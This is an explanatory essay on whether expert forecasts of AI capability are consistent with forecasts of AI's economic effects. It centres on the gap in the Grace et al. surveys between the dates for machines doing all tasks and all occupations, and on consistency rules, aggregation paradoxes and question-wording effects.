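# Do forecasts of AI capability agree with forecasts of its economic effects?

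## What it takes for both forecasts to be true

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) capability concern what machines will be able to do and by when, and economic forecasts concern how the use of those machines will affect output, jobs and wages. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that computer scientists and survey researchers have mostly studied capability, while economists have studied how technologies spread and affect the economy. Anyone planning for AI needs both kinds of forecast, and so needs to know whether they are consistent.

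A large survey shows why the two kinds of forecast might not both be true. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the views of 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the chance that every occupation would be fully automatable did not reach 50% until 2116. Both questions concerned technical feasibility. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, as it seems to be, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later.

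Opinion has moved since 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts) had, within nine months, raised their expectations of AI's impact. But the logical relation between the two survey questions is the same whatever year they are asked. Because a 50% chance cannot turn out true or false as a plain statement can, calling both forecasts "true" here means that one reasonable person can hold both at once.

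### Capability, adoption and economic effect

A capability forecast describes what AI systems could do if someone chose to build and use them. Adoption is their actual use, and the economic effect is the resulting change in output, employment, wages or inequality. These can occur decades apart. For example, an AI system might be able to read medical scans as well as any radiologist in 2030, but hospitals might not rely on it until 2045 because of liability law. Even then, the number of radiologists might rise if cheaper scans bring in more patients.

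Careful survey questions separate what AI can do from how much people use it. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". Karger and colleagues, who surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public, described three levels of AI capability in 2030 and warned that regulation, social norms or slow integration could delay its use. They counted a capability as achieved only if a system could do the work about as reliably as a human professional, for no more than that professional's salary over the same time. They asked separately about adoption, measured as the share of work hours assisted by generative AI.

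Readers and specialists alike easily lose the distinction between capability and deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the 2116 estimate as one that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". That reading would explain the 69-year gap between the two forecasts, since 69 years is a long but imaginable time for a technology to spread through every trade. But the survey question was worded to exclude that reading. Some respondents may have misread the question this way, but that hypothesis needs its own evidence.

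It also matters whether a forecast is about tasks or whole occupations. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Experienced workers judged how well AI models did the tasks. On those that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend holds, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, at a "minimally sufficient" level of quality.

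That capability result is striking, but it does not translate into a percentage of jobs. Most occupations include work that is not text. Errors also accumulate. A machine that gets each of ten tasks right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. So someone can expect both very high success on tasks and few fully automatable occupations without contradiction. This explanation does not work for the 2023 survey, because its wording covers "every" task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do the leftover parts of a job, unless one thinks that combining tasks into a job is a further skill that is not itself a task.

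On the economic side, four measures come up repeatedly, and they are easy to confuse.

- Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a period, adjusted for inflation, and GDP growth is its percentage change.
- Labor productivity is the value produced per hour worked.
- Total factor productivity (TFP) is how much output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital together, so it rises when better methods, and not merely more machines, lie behind the gain.
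- The labor force participation rate is the share of the adult population that is working or looking for work (in US statistics, civilians aged 16 and over who live outside institutions such as prisons).

The definitions of these measures limit which forecasts can be true together. GDP growth is roughly growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour, if both cover the whole economy. A forecaster who expects productivity to grow by 4% a year and GDP by 3% has implicitly forecast that total hours will shrink by about 1% a year. Participation is an unreliable indicator of job loss because a laid-off worker who keeps looking for work still counts as participating, so employment can fall sharply while participation barely changes.

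### Three tests of consistency

Two forecasts can clash in three ways, and the objection is much stronger in some cases than in others.

The logical test applies when one event entails another, or when two questions describe the same event in different words. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tests forecasts made by AI systems, but its simple checks apply equally to people. The probability that women will hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 and the probability that they will not must add up to one. Rephrasing a question about the Cavendish banana's share of world exports must not change the answer. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) adds a consequence check, which requires an event to be at least as probable as anything that entails it. This check applies to the 2047 and 2116 dates if doing all tasks entails doing all occupations,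 and the rephrasing check applies if the two milestones are the same.

The probabilistic test is whether conditional forecasts, which assume that some scenario comes true, are consistent with unconditional ones. By Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), since both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. P(B) can't be lower than that probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to human-level machines by 2047, and an 80% chance, if they arrive by then, that half of all jobs will have gone by 2060. That forecaster must also give at least a 40% chance (0.5 × 0.8) that half of all jobs will have gone by 2060. If the forecaster gives only 10%, the three forecasts are inconsistent and at least one has to change.

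The economic test is looser, requiring that the answers fit some defensible model of how an economy works. Someone could expect machines to surpass people at most work by 2030 and GDP to grow by 2.5% a year until 2050 without violating logic or probability theory. But they would have to explain why such capable machines would add so little to growth. Adoption might take decades, for example, or production might depend on a scarce input that machines cannot replace.

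Economic models allow a wide range of effects. Karger and colleagues describe standard models as ambiguous about employment, with rapid technological change having an indeterminate effect in the short run and a neutral one in the long run. On growth, the work they review ranges from an estimate that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity to models in which growth keeps accelerating because machines automate research as well as production. The range is this wide partly because the low estimate assumes limited near-term AI, while the high ones assume AI that can replace people almost everywhere. A model can therefore support a growth forecast only if it assumes the same level of capability as the forecast, so a model of limited AI can't justify forecasting modest growth from machines that outperform everyone.

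### The ordering rule

The consequence check has a counterpart for dates. Suppose that A entails B. Then in every possible future where A has happened by a given year, B has happened by that year as well. There may be other futures in which B happens without A. So for every year t,

P(B by t) ≥ P(A by t).

The median date for A is the year by which its probability reaches 50%. By that year the probability of B is also at least 50%, so the median date for B cannot be later. The same is true of the 10% date, the 90% date and every other percentile.

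If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, then an even chance of the first by 2047 requires at least an even chance of the second by 2047. Grace and colleagues put the link cautiously, writing that reaching the milestone for tasks seems either to imply that the one for occupations has been reached or to suggest that it is close. "Close" would allow a gap of some years, but it is hard to see how it would allow the 69 years between the two forecasts.

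The rule is also weaker when the two questions make different assumptions. Respondents to the question about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, but those asked about occupations were not. If a forecaster sees a 20% chance of disruption, and an even chance of A by 2047 without it, the chance of B by 2047 is only guaranteed to be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The median for B may then fall somewhat later. For this to delay the median by most of a century, the forecaster would have to give disruption a high probability or expect the chance of A to grow very slowly after 2047.

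### The mixture rule

Economic surveys often ask for growth under several AI scenarios and then for growth overall. If the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap, the overall mean is fixed by the other answers:

overall mean = the sum, over scenarios, of (probability of the scenario × mean under that scenario).

If someone thinks slow and fast AI progress are equally likely, and expects 2% growth in the slow case and 6% in the fast case, their overall growth forecast has to be 4%. A forecast of 2.5% would contradict their other estimates.

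Most surveys ask for medians, however, and the rule for medians is much weaker. The overall median need only lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians. *Minimum Wasserstein Distance Estimator under Finite Location-scale Mixtures* (2021), a statistics paper, proves this for any percentile. Every scenario has at least half its probability at or below the highest scenario median, so any weighted average of the scenarios does too, and the overall median cannot be higher. By the same reasoning, it cannot be lower than the lowest scenario median.

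The mean and median of a growth forecast can be far apart. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance to growth very close to 2% and a 40% chance to growth very close to 10%, the mean is 5.2%. The median is still about 2%, because the slower outcome has more than half the probability. So a median forecast near the historical average is compatible with a large chance of much faster growth, and a reader who sees only the median can't tell how large that chance is.

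Karger and colleagues checked their respondents' answers against both rules. To apply the weighted-average rule, they had to assume that each person's mean and median were equal, which is reasonable for a symmetrical forecast but badly wrong in a case like the one above. They removed answers from the main analysis only for breaking the range rule, which doesn't need that assumption.

### Inconsistent people and inconsistent groups

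These rules all apply to a single person's forecasts. Published forecasts nearly always summarize the forecasts of many people, and a summary can be inconsistent even when each person's forecasts are consistent.

The majority views of a group of experts can be inconsistent even when each expert's views are consistent. For example, one expert might believe that AI will match people by 2040, that such AI would transform the economy, and that the economy will be transformed. A second agrees about the AI but thinks the economy would absorb it, and so expects no transformation. A third doubts that the AI will arrive and expects no transformation, but accepts that such AI would cause one. Two of the three then believe that the AI is coming, two that it would transform the economy, and two that no transformation will happen. This is a version of the doctrinal paradox. *Individual Coherence and Group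 Coherence*, by Briggs, Cariani and colleagues, discusses it among other puzzles about collective judgment.

Such a group has not necessarily done anything wrong. In *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, Easwaran and Stern discuss the philosopher David Christensen's point that groups, like individuals, can suffer for failing to cohere, but there is no general rational pressure on one person's degrees of belief to cohere with another's. Problems arise when someone reads the group's numbers as one expert's view of the future.

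Median probabilities may not add up to 100%, even when each person's probabilities do. Suppose three people assign probabilities to three outcomes, each giving 80% to a different outcome and 10% to each of the others. The median for each outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. The mean for each outcome is a third, so the means add up to 100%, as they always do when each person's probabilities add up to 100%. In real data the discrepancy is usually small. The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave the slow, moderate and rapid AI scenarios mean probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, which add up to 100%, while the medians of 38.3%, 50.0% and 10.0% add up to 98.3%.

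The same thing happens across different quantities. The Federal Reserve (2023) publishes medians of its policymakers' economic projections, calculated separately for each variable and period. The median for growth may therefore come from one policymaker and the median for unemployment from another, and possibly no policymaker projected both. Similarly, a set of median forecasts for GDP, productivity and participation may not match any one forecaster's view.

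Sometimes different people answer each question. The headline number on the forecasting site Metaculus is a median of users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones, according to Metaculus' *FAQ*. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a forum discussion of the site's numbers, notes that predictions on related questions can be fairly inconsistent because different users answer each. *Metaculus introduces multiple choice questions* announced a format in which the probabilities a user gives to the options must sum to 100%. This rule keeps each user's forecast consistent, but it would not by itself stop the three medians above from coming to 30%.

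Averaging conditional forecasts can also give a group an overall forecast that none of its members holds. Suppose Ana gives fast AI an 80% chance and expects 4% growth if it comes, while Ben gives it a 20% chance and expects 10%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise, so by the mixture rule each expects 3.6% growth overall. Averaging their answers to each question gives a 50% chance of fast AI, with 7% growth if it comes and 2% if it doesn't, which implies overall growth of 4.5%. Weighting each person's conditional forecast by the probability that person gave to the condition fixes this. Ana's 4% then counts four times as much as Ben's 10%, so the group's growth forecast with fast AI becomes 5.2% and its overall forecast returns to 3.6%. Karger and colleagues make this adjustment when they pool whole distributions. In *Groupthink*, Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014) show that there are limits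 on how members' views can be combined if the group's probabilities are to respond to new evidence as one person's should, and they prove two impossibility results about such combinations.

Combining a group's forecasts preserves orderings much more reliably than sums. If every member dates B no later than A, the group's average and median dates for B are also no later than those for A. This holds for the median because at least half the members date A at or before the group's median for A. Those members also date B at or before that point, so the median for B cannot be later. Averaging the members' whole probability curves, as Grace and colleagues did to get 2047 and 2116, also preserves the order, because at every year each person's curve for B is at least as high as their curve for A.

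Aggregation alone therefore cannot explain the 69-year gap. Different people gave the two dates, with 1,714 answering about tasks and 774 about occupations, so chance differences between the samples could explain some of the gap. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than sixty years. Either respondents did not see one milestone as entailing the other, or they gave different answers about the same future because of how the questions were asked. The results do not show that any individual researcher gave contradictory answers, because the survey asked different people for each date.

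## AI researchers on all tasks and all occupations, 2016 to 2023

The gap between the two dates appeared before the 2023 survey. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers almost identical questions four times since 2016, and results are available for three of the surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the answers of 352 researchers, 21% of the authors contacted from two leading machine-learning conferences. The 2022 survey drew on the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey had 2,778 because it covered six publication venues.

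Respondents in each survey were randomly assigned either the question about tasks or the one about occupations. The two groups should differ only by chance, so any large difference in their answers must come mostly from the questions.

### The two milestones

The question about tasks concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore any part of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror. They had to estimate when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, and assume that human science would continue without major negative disruption.

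In the question about occupations, an occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, with the same exception for jurors and the same instruction about feasibility. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives once this is true of every occupation. Grace and colleagues explained it to respondents as the point at which machines "could be built to carry out the task" at lower cost and to a higher standard than people, whatever the occupation. This wording treats an occupation as a task, so a close reader has little reason to think of jobs as more than tasks. Requiring only that machines "could be built" is also, if anything, a lower bar than requiring machines that can already do the work.

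Grace and colleagues give these pooled results for the three surveys:

| Survey | HLMI answers | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL answers | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 97 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 202 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The 2016 survey's date for FAOL is reported as both 2138 and 2136, a difference that doesn't affect the conclusions here. The 2017 paper put FAOL 122 years away, which gives 2138. The appendix to the 2023 results also gives 2138, but the main text gives 2136.

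The FAOL date is much less stable than the HLMI date. Between 2016 and 2022, the FAOL date moved later by 26 years, while the HLMI date moved earlier by one year. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL date moved earlier by 48 years. Small samples probably explain part of this instability, since only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016.

Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025 she described its results as "coming soon" in the surveys' methodology FAQ, but they had not appeared on the AI Impacts blog by May 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written in early 2026, also treats the 2023 survey as the latest large one. The published answers therefore predate most of the AI progress of the past three years, and they are better read as past expert opinion than as current opinion.

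### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent in these surveys gave three points on a probability curve. A random half got the fixed-probabilities version and estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half got the fixed-years version and, in 2023, estimated the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last figure was 40 years, a mistake in an early survey that Grace kept so that results would stay comparable. Fixed-years questions produce later dates, and the published curves combine both versions.

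To turn three points into a curve, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a common model for waiting times. It has two adjustable numbers. The shape, k, governs how slowly the probability starts to rise, and the scale, θ, stretches the curve along the time axis. The fitting procedure finds the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the respondent's three points, measured by squared error. The group's forecast is the plain average of the individual curves at each year t:

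F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

The 50% date is the year in which this average reaches one half.

A curve with two parameters can match two points exactly, but usually not three. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found some very poor fits in the 2023 data. One respondent thought a milestone was 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points, though, the group's dates barely changed. The poor fits seem to be too few to matter much in an average of hundreds of responses.

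The average also hides disagreement among respondents. Adamczewski found that individual forecasts for FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2116 therefore reflects disagreement more than individual uncertainty. Many respondents think full automation will almost certainly have happened by around then, and many others think it almost certainly will not have. The HLMI forecasts are not split as sharply.

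### How far 2116 lies beyond the questions

The fixed-years version of the FAOL question in 2023 covered no year after 2073, so for people who got that version, a date like 2116 is extrapolated from a curve fitted to their answers.

An invented respondent shows how much freedom this leaves. The median answers in that half of the sample were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50, so suppose that one person gave exactly those. A gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 94 years fits them almost perfectly:

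F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/94) × (1 + t/94)

This curve gives 0.5%, 2% and 10% for the three periods and reaches 50% after about 158 years, in 2181. A lognormal curve, another standard model for waiting times, fits the same answers just as well but reaches 50% after about 229 years, in 2252. The answers are not enough to tell which curve is right. They also don't show that this person would ever give even odds, because both curves eventually climb toward 100% whatever the person believes.

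The choice of curve affects the group's date less than this example suggests. The invented respondent has a 26% chance of FAOL by 2116 under the gamma curve and 22% under the lognormal. An average over many people hardly changes if each such person contributes 22% instead of 26%, which may be why Adamczewski found that the choice of curve matters so little.

The fixed-probabilities half named their own dates, as far away as they liked. Their median date for an even chance of FAOL was 70 years off, in 2093. (The mean was about 784,000 years, because the analysis enters "never" as 100 million years, and a handful of such answers swamps everything else.) Extrapolation therefore affects the size of the gap but did not create it. The raw answers, before anyone fits a curve, already contain it:

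| Question in 2023 | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

In the last row, the FAOL respondents considered a period ten years longer and still gave a far lower chance. The median date for near-certainty about HLMI, 50 years away, is also earlier than the median date for even odds on FAOL. Readers who distrust the 69-year figure could reasonably use the 50-year difference in the second row, but the puzzle would remain.

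Adamczewski regards the two questions as different wordings of one question, and pools the answers into a single forecast with a 50% date of 2073. He worries that readers who see two dates will pick the one they like. Of the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the rest gave neither. A pooled date prevents this selection, but it also hides the disagreement between the questions, and 2073 is a good summary only if both questions are about the same event.

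### Why the dates might differ

If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) should be no later than the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at any given probability. In all three surveys, the FAOL date is later at both 10% and 50% probability.

Respondents' forecasts for single jobs are also inconsistent with their forecasts for HLMI. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, but a 50% chance of automating AI researchers within 109 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. In 2023, respondents again predicted that surgeons and AI researchers would be automatable later than HLMI. A satisfactory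 explanation therefore has to account for the inconsistency in a single desk job as well as in the whole economy.

**Disruption to science.** Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues undisturbed, so FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or other catastrophes. This is hard to believe as a full explanation. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, the chance of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, when the chance of HLMI, given undisturbed science, has already passed 50%. Under the ordering rule, the chance of FAOL must be at least the chance of undisturbed science multiplied by that 50%, so the chance of undisturbed science until 2051 can be at most 40%. FAOL respondents would on average have to expect a major disruption by then with at least 60% probability, and include it in their forecasts without being prompted.

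The earlier questions seem a strong candidate for explaining the gap between the FAOL and HLMI forecasts. After the four named jobs, FAOL respondents had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and say when that would happen. They then answered the question about all occupations with the hardest case they could think of fresh in mind. HLMI respondents got no such prompt, so they may well have pictured typical tasks when they read "every task", although the date depends on the most difficult one. The earlier questions can't explain the whole gap, because the forecasts for AI researchers were already late before anyone had to name a last occupation.

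In the 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues suggest that the word "occupations" may make people think of manual work in a way that "tasks" does not. They got the idea from testing the questions on people who were asked to think aloud as they answered. This would explain the late date for surgeons.

The other answers mostly count against it. Asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Healthcare, which involves a lot of manual work, had 56 answers, and management had 49. Construction and repair did not make the top five. Respondents also expected AI researchers, who work mostly at a keyboard, to be automated later than surgeons. The survey's list of narrow tasks included folding laundry, assembling LEGO sets and wiring a house, so people who had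 seen those examples can hardly have taken "task" to mean only mental work.

The preprint also suggests that respondents may have read FAOL as requiring the actual use of machines, despite the instruction. This might explain why the all-occupations date is later than the date for any single job, since only that question carries the label "full automation of labor", which sounds like a change in the economy. But respondents don't seem to have added decades for adoption when they dated single jobs. In 2016 they expected trucking to be automatable in 10 to 13 years, depending on where they had studied, even though replacing truck drivers involves regulators, insurers and many existing trucks. They gave AI research one of the latest dates, even though AI laboratories would presumably be among the fastest adopters of a machine that does it.

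The economist Jakub Growiec argues that the two dates should be close, even allowing for the time adoption takes. He points out that "all tasks" includes managerial, political and strategic decisions. If a firm automated everyone except its chief executive, that person would slow the whole firm down, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and a competitor that had also automated the chief executive could take its customers. Competition would therefore push firms toward full automation soon after it became feasible, with some delay from costs, laws and perhaps a preference for dealing with people. Growiec suspects that some respondents placed FAOL far in the future because they resisted the implication that AI would be in charge.

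The argument about competition is useful against anyone who attributes the gap to slow adoption, because they would have to explain why employers would keep hiring people for more than half a century when machines could do every job better and more cheaply. A law requiring human directors could preserve a few jobs, but it is hard to see it doing so across the economy. However, the argument allows for delays that the survey's definition of FAOL rules out. Machines must already be cheaper under that definition, and respondents are asked to set adoption aside, so neither cost nor law should delay FAOL at all.

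The suggestion about resistance is weaker. Machines that do every task would be in charge just as surely as machines that do every job, so reluctance to admit this should have led researchers to give later dates for both. These researchers were also not especially reluctant to consider such outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, put the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction at 10% or more.

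**Jobs as more than tasks.** People may think of a task as narrow and well specified, and of an occupation as also including vague responsibilities that nobody would list as tasks. The forecasts about AI research fit this well. In 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to replicate a good machine-learning paper in 12 years, and to carry out a study and write such a paper in 19. These are central parts of an AI researcher's work, but respondents put the automation of the whole occupation later than HLMI, which they expected in 24 years. Evidently they thought their job involved much more than producing papers. But the rest of the job, such as choosing problems or supervising students, also falls under "every task" if the phrase is read literally. For this explanation to hold, respondents must have taken "every task" to mean something like "every task of the kind one could put on a list".

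The best guess is probably that respondents asked about HLMI thought of narrow tasks, while those asked about FAOL thought of hard cases. If so, the two groups imagined different futures because the questions supplied different examples, and neither date is a considered forecast of when machines will be able to do everything.

Another result slightly favors the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance during their time in it, then estimated how long the rest would take at the same pace. The median estimate was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. The method is rough because nobody knows how many areas have to reach human level before machines can do every task. It also assumes a constant pace, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half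 of their time in the area.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The existing data could help test whether examples shape what people take "every task" to mean. Each respondent forecast four tasks drawn at random from the list of 39, and the anonymized answers are public. If examples matter, respondents who saw the hardest tasks should have given later dates for HLMI, provided that they saw those tasks before the HLMI question. But the data cannot separate the effects of the disruption instruction, the earlier questions and the word "occupation", because every FAOL respondent was asked about occupations without the instruction and after the same series of questions about jobs.

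A new survey could vary these four features independently. It would ask about either tasks or occupations, with or without the assumption of undisturbed science, with or without the named jobs beforehand, and with or without a sentence stating that physical work counts. If it had 2,488 respondents, the number who answered one question or the other in 2023, each of the 16 versions would have only about 155. But each comparison of interest would use the whole sample, with around 1,244 people in each group.

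The explanations predict different results. If the earlier questions are responsible, asking about HLMI after the questions on surgeons and AI researchers should move its date toward the FAOL date, and asking about FAOL without those questions should make its date earlier. If expected disruption is responsible, adding the instruction to the FAOL question should close most of the gap. If physical work is responsible, the clarifying sentence should delay the HLMI date and leave the FAOL date roughly unchanged. If the gap remained after all these changes, that would suggest the word "occupation" itself is responsible.

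A different treatment could test the role of adoption. One group would give two dates for occupations, first for when machines could do them all and then for when machines will actually be doing most of them. This group would have less reason to include the adoption lag in the first date, so if adoption is the cause, that date should be earlier than the usual FAOL date.

It would also help to ask some people about both milestones, in random order, and then ask whether machines that can do every task could still be unable to do some occupations. People who say yes have a reason for the gap between their dates and could explain it. If someone says no but still gives dates decades apart, their forecasts are inconsistent.

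### How the task forecasts have aged

Of the forecasts in these surveys, only those about narrow tasks can already be checked against events. In 2023, respondents expected the mathematical tasks to take unusually long. They gave AI a 50% chance of routinely proving theorems publishable in top journals by 2045. They gave it the same chance of solving a long-standing open problem by 2050, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

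The open-problem milestone requires a machine to solve a problem from a list "without more input from humans", so a proof that mathematicians guided would not count. Any long-standing problem on the list qualifies, whether or not it carries a prize.

The 2016 group expected mathematics to take even longer, with a median of about 43 years before a machine could prove publishable theorems. They expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a contest for young mathematicians, in about 34 years, or by 2050. The 2023 respondents gave this at least an even chance of happening within ten years. Grace and colleagues note that the AI system AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. The Olympiad is a different contest, so the medal does not settle the Putnam forecast, but it suggests that 2050 is much too late.

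Researchers seem to have been too hopeful about some physical tasks and too cautious about at least some mathematics, which belongs to the category of work they most often named as the last to be automated. In 2016 the median forecast for a machine that folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee was under six years, which would have been early 2022. In late 2023 respondents still placed it in the future. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across the surveys, 15 had later forecast dates in the 2022 and 2023 surveys than in the 2016 survey.

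In 2023, researchers forecast the open-problem milestone three years later than HLMI. This need not be a contradiction, since machines could outdo every human worker without solving a problem that has defeated all of them. But it would be a mistake to treat HLMI as a prerequisite for solving the open problems, because a machine could solve one of them and still be unable to wire a house.

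## How much question wording moves AI forecasts

If small changes in wording often move AI forecasts by decades, the 69-year gap between the forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations may need no special explanation. Researchers have measured several such wording effects, so we can check how unusual a gap that large is.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

In the cleanest experiment, part of the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of two question formats for the whole survey. The fixed-years format asks for the chance of a milestone by given dates, while the fixed-probabilities format asks when the chance will reach given levels. The pooled forecast reached an even chance of HLMI after 34 years among the 837 people given the fixed-years format, and after 17 years among the 875 given the other.

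Respondents in both formats give points on the same curve, so the two groups' dates should differ only by chance. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two formats' results, 2040 and 2057, and nobody knows which is the better forecast.

Earlier surveys found the same effect. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* put the two dates 46 and 29 years away. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyzed a 2019 survey and estimated that the fixed-probabilities format shortened forecasts by 57%. When the model included both the format and respondents' backgrounds, only the format significantly predicted the dates. A similar regression by Grace and colleagues on the 2016 answers implies that the format shortened forecasts by about 29%, though with a 95% range from 1% to 49%.

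| Survey | Years to an even chance of HLMI, fixed years | Years to an even chance of HLMI, fixed probabilities | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | 29% (regression) |
| 2019 | – | – | 57% (regression) |
| 2022 | 46 | 29 | 37% |
| 2023 | 34 | 17 | 50% |

The raw answers from 2016 show where the effect is largest. Suppose the median respondent puts an even chance of HLMI 40 years away. Half the respondents then think the chance within 40 years is at least 50%, so people asked directly about 40 years should give a median of about 50%. They gave 30%. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists medians for single occupations as well, which allow the same comparison:

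| Milestone in 2016 | Period | Chance implied by fixed-probabilities answers | Chance given in fixed-years answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeon | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
| All occupations | 50 years | 10% | 3% |

The question format made no difference to the ten-year forecast for truck drivers, a job that many companies were already trying to automate, but it made a very large difference to forecasts for the job of AI researcher. The effect seems to grow when people have less information, although even for truck drivers the two formats produced different probabilities of automation within 20 years (90% and 75%).

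Nobody has established why the effect occurs. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* notes that it also appeared among workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, so it is not peculiar to AI experts. One plausible explanation is that the fixed-probabilities format implies that the chance will someday reach 90%. A respondent who doubts that HLMI is possible has to reject that premise by writing "never", but can enter 0% in the other format.

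Another explanation is that people have a range of probabilities in mind. Someone might think the chance of HLMI within 40 years is between 30% and 70%. They report the low end when asked for a probability, but name the earliest year that seems defensible when asked when the chance reaches 50%. This would fit the small effect for truck drivers, since people presumably have a narrower range in mind for that job. But the explanation requires people to be cautious about probabilities and bold about years, and it is not obvious why they would be.

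Checking the forecasts against events would be of limited help. Respondents also forecast narrow tasks in their assigned format, so researchers could score the two formats on tasks whose dates have passed. But the format that gives earlier dates will do better where progress is faster than expected, as it has been in mathematics, and worse where progress is slower, as with folding laundry. A fair test would therefore need many tasks of both kinds.

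In 2023 the forecast date for all occupations was 93 years away and the date for all tasks was 24 years away, a ratio of almost four. Question format changed the HLMI date by a factor of two. The gap between tasks and occupations is therefore larger than this known wording effect, but it is only about as large as two such effects multiplied together, so wording could still be responsible.

The question format cannot have caused the gap between the forecasts for HLMI and for automating all occupations, because Grace and colleagues split the respondents to both questions between formats in the same way. Even the comparison that narrows the gap most leaves 30 years of it. In 2023 the median answer in the fixed-years format gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median answer in the fixed-probabilities format, which produces earlier dates, gave the automation of all occupations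 an even chance within 70 years.

### Why very small probabilities are a special case

The Forecasting Research Institute reported a much larger wording effect in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). When members of the public gave the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey, the researchers first showed people ten reference probabilities, including the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn becomes US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

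For extinction caused by AI, the new median was 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues describe the two answers about AI as nearly six orders of magnitude apart and cite the result as an extreme example of a framing effect. The respondents were college graduates, so unfamiliarity with percentages does not explain the gap.

The test changed both the response format and the examples, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Both probably matter. People who answer in percentages tend to use whole numbers, so someone who considers an event extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. On a percentage scale, 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion are less than one percentage point apart. The "1 in X" format makes such differences easier to express, but examples about lightning deaths and future presidents also suggest that an answer in the millions is normal.

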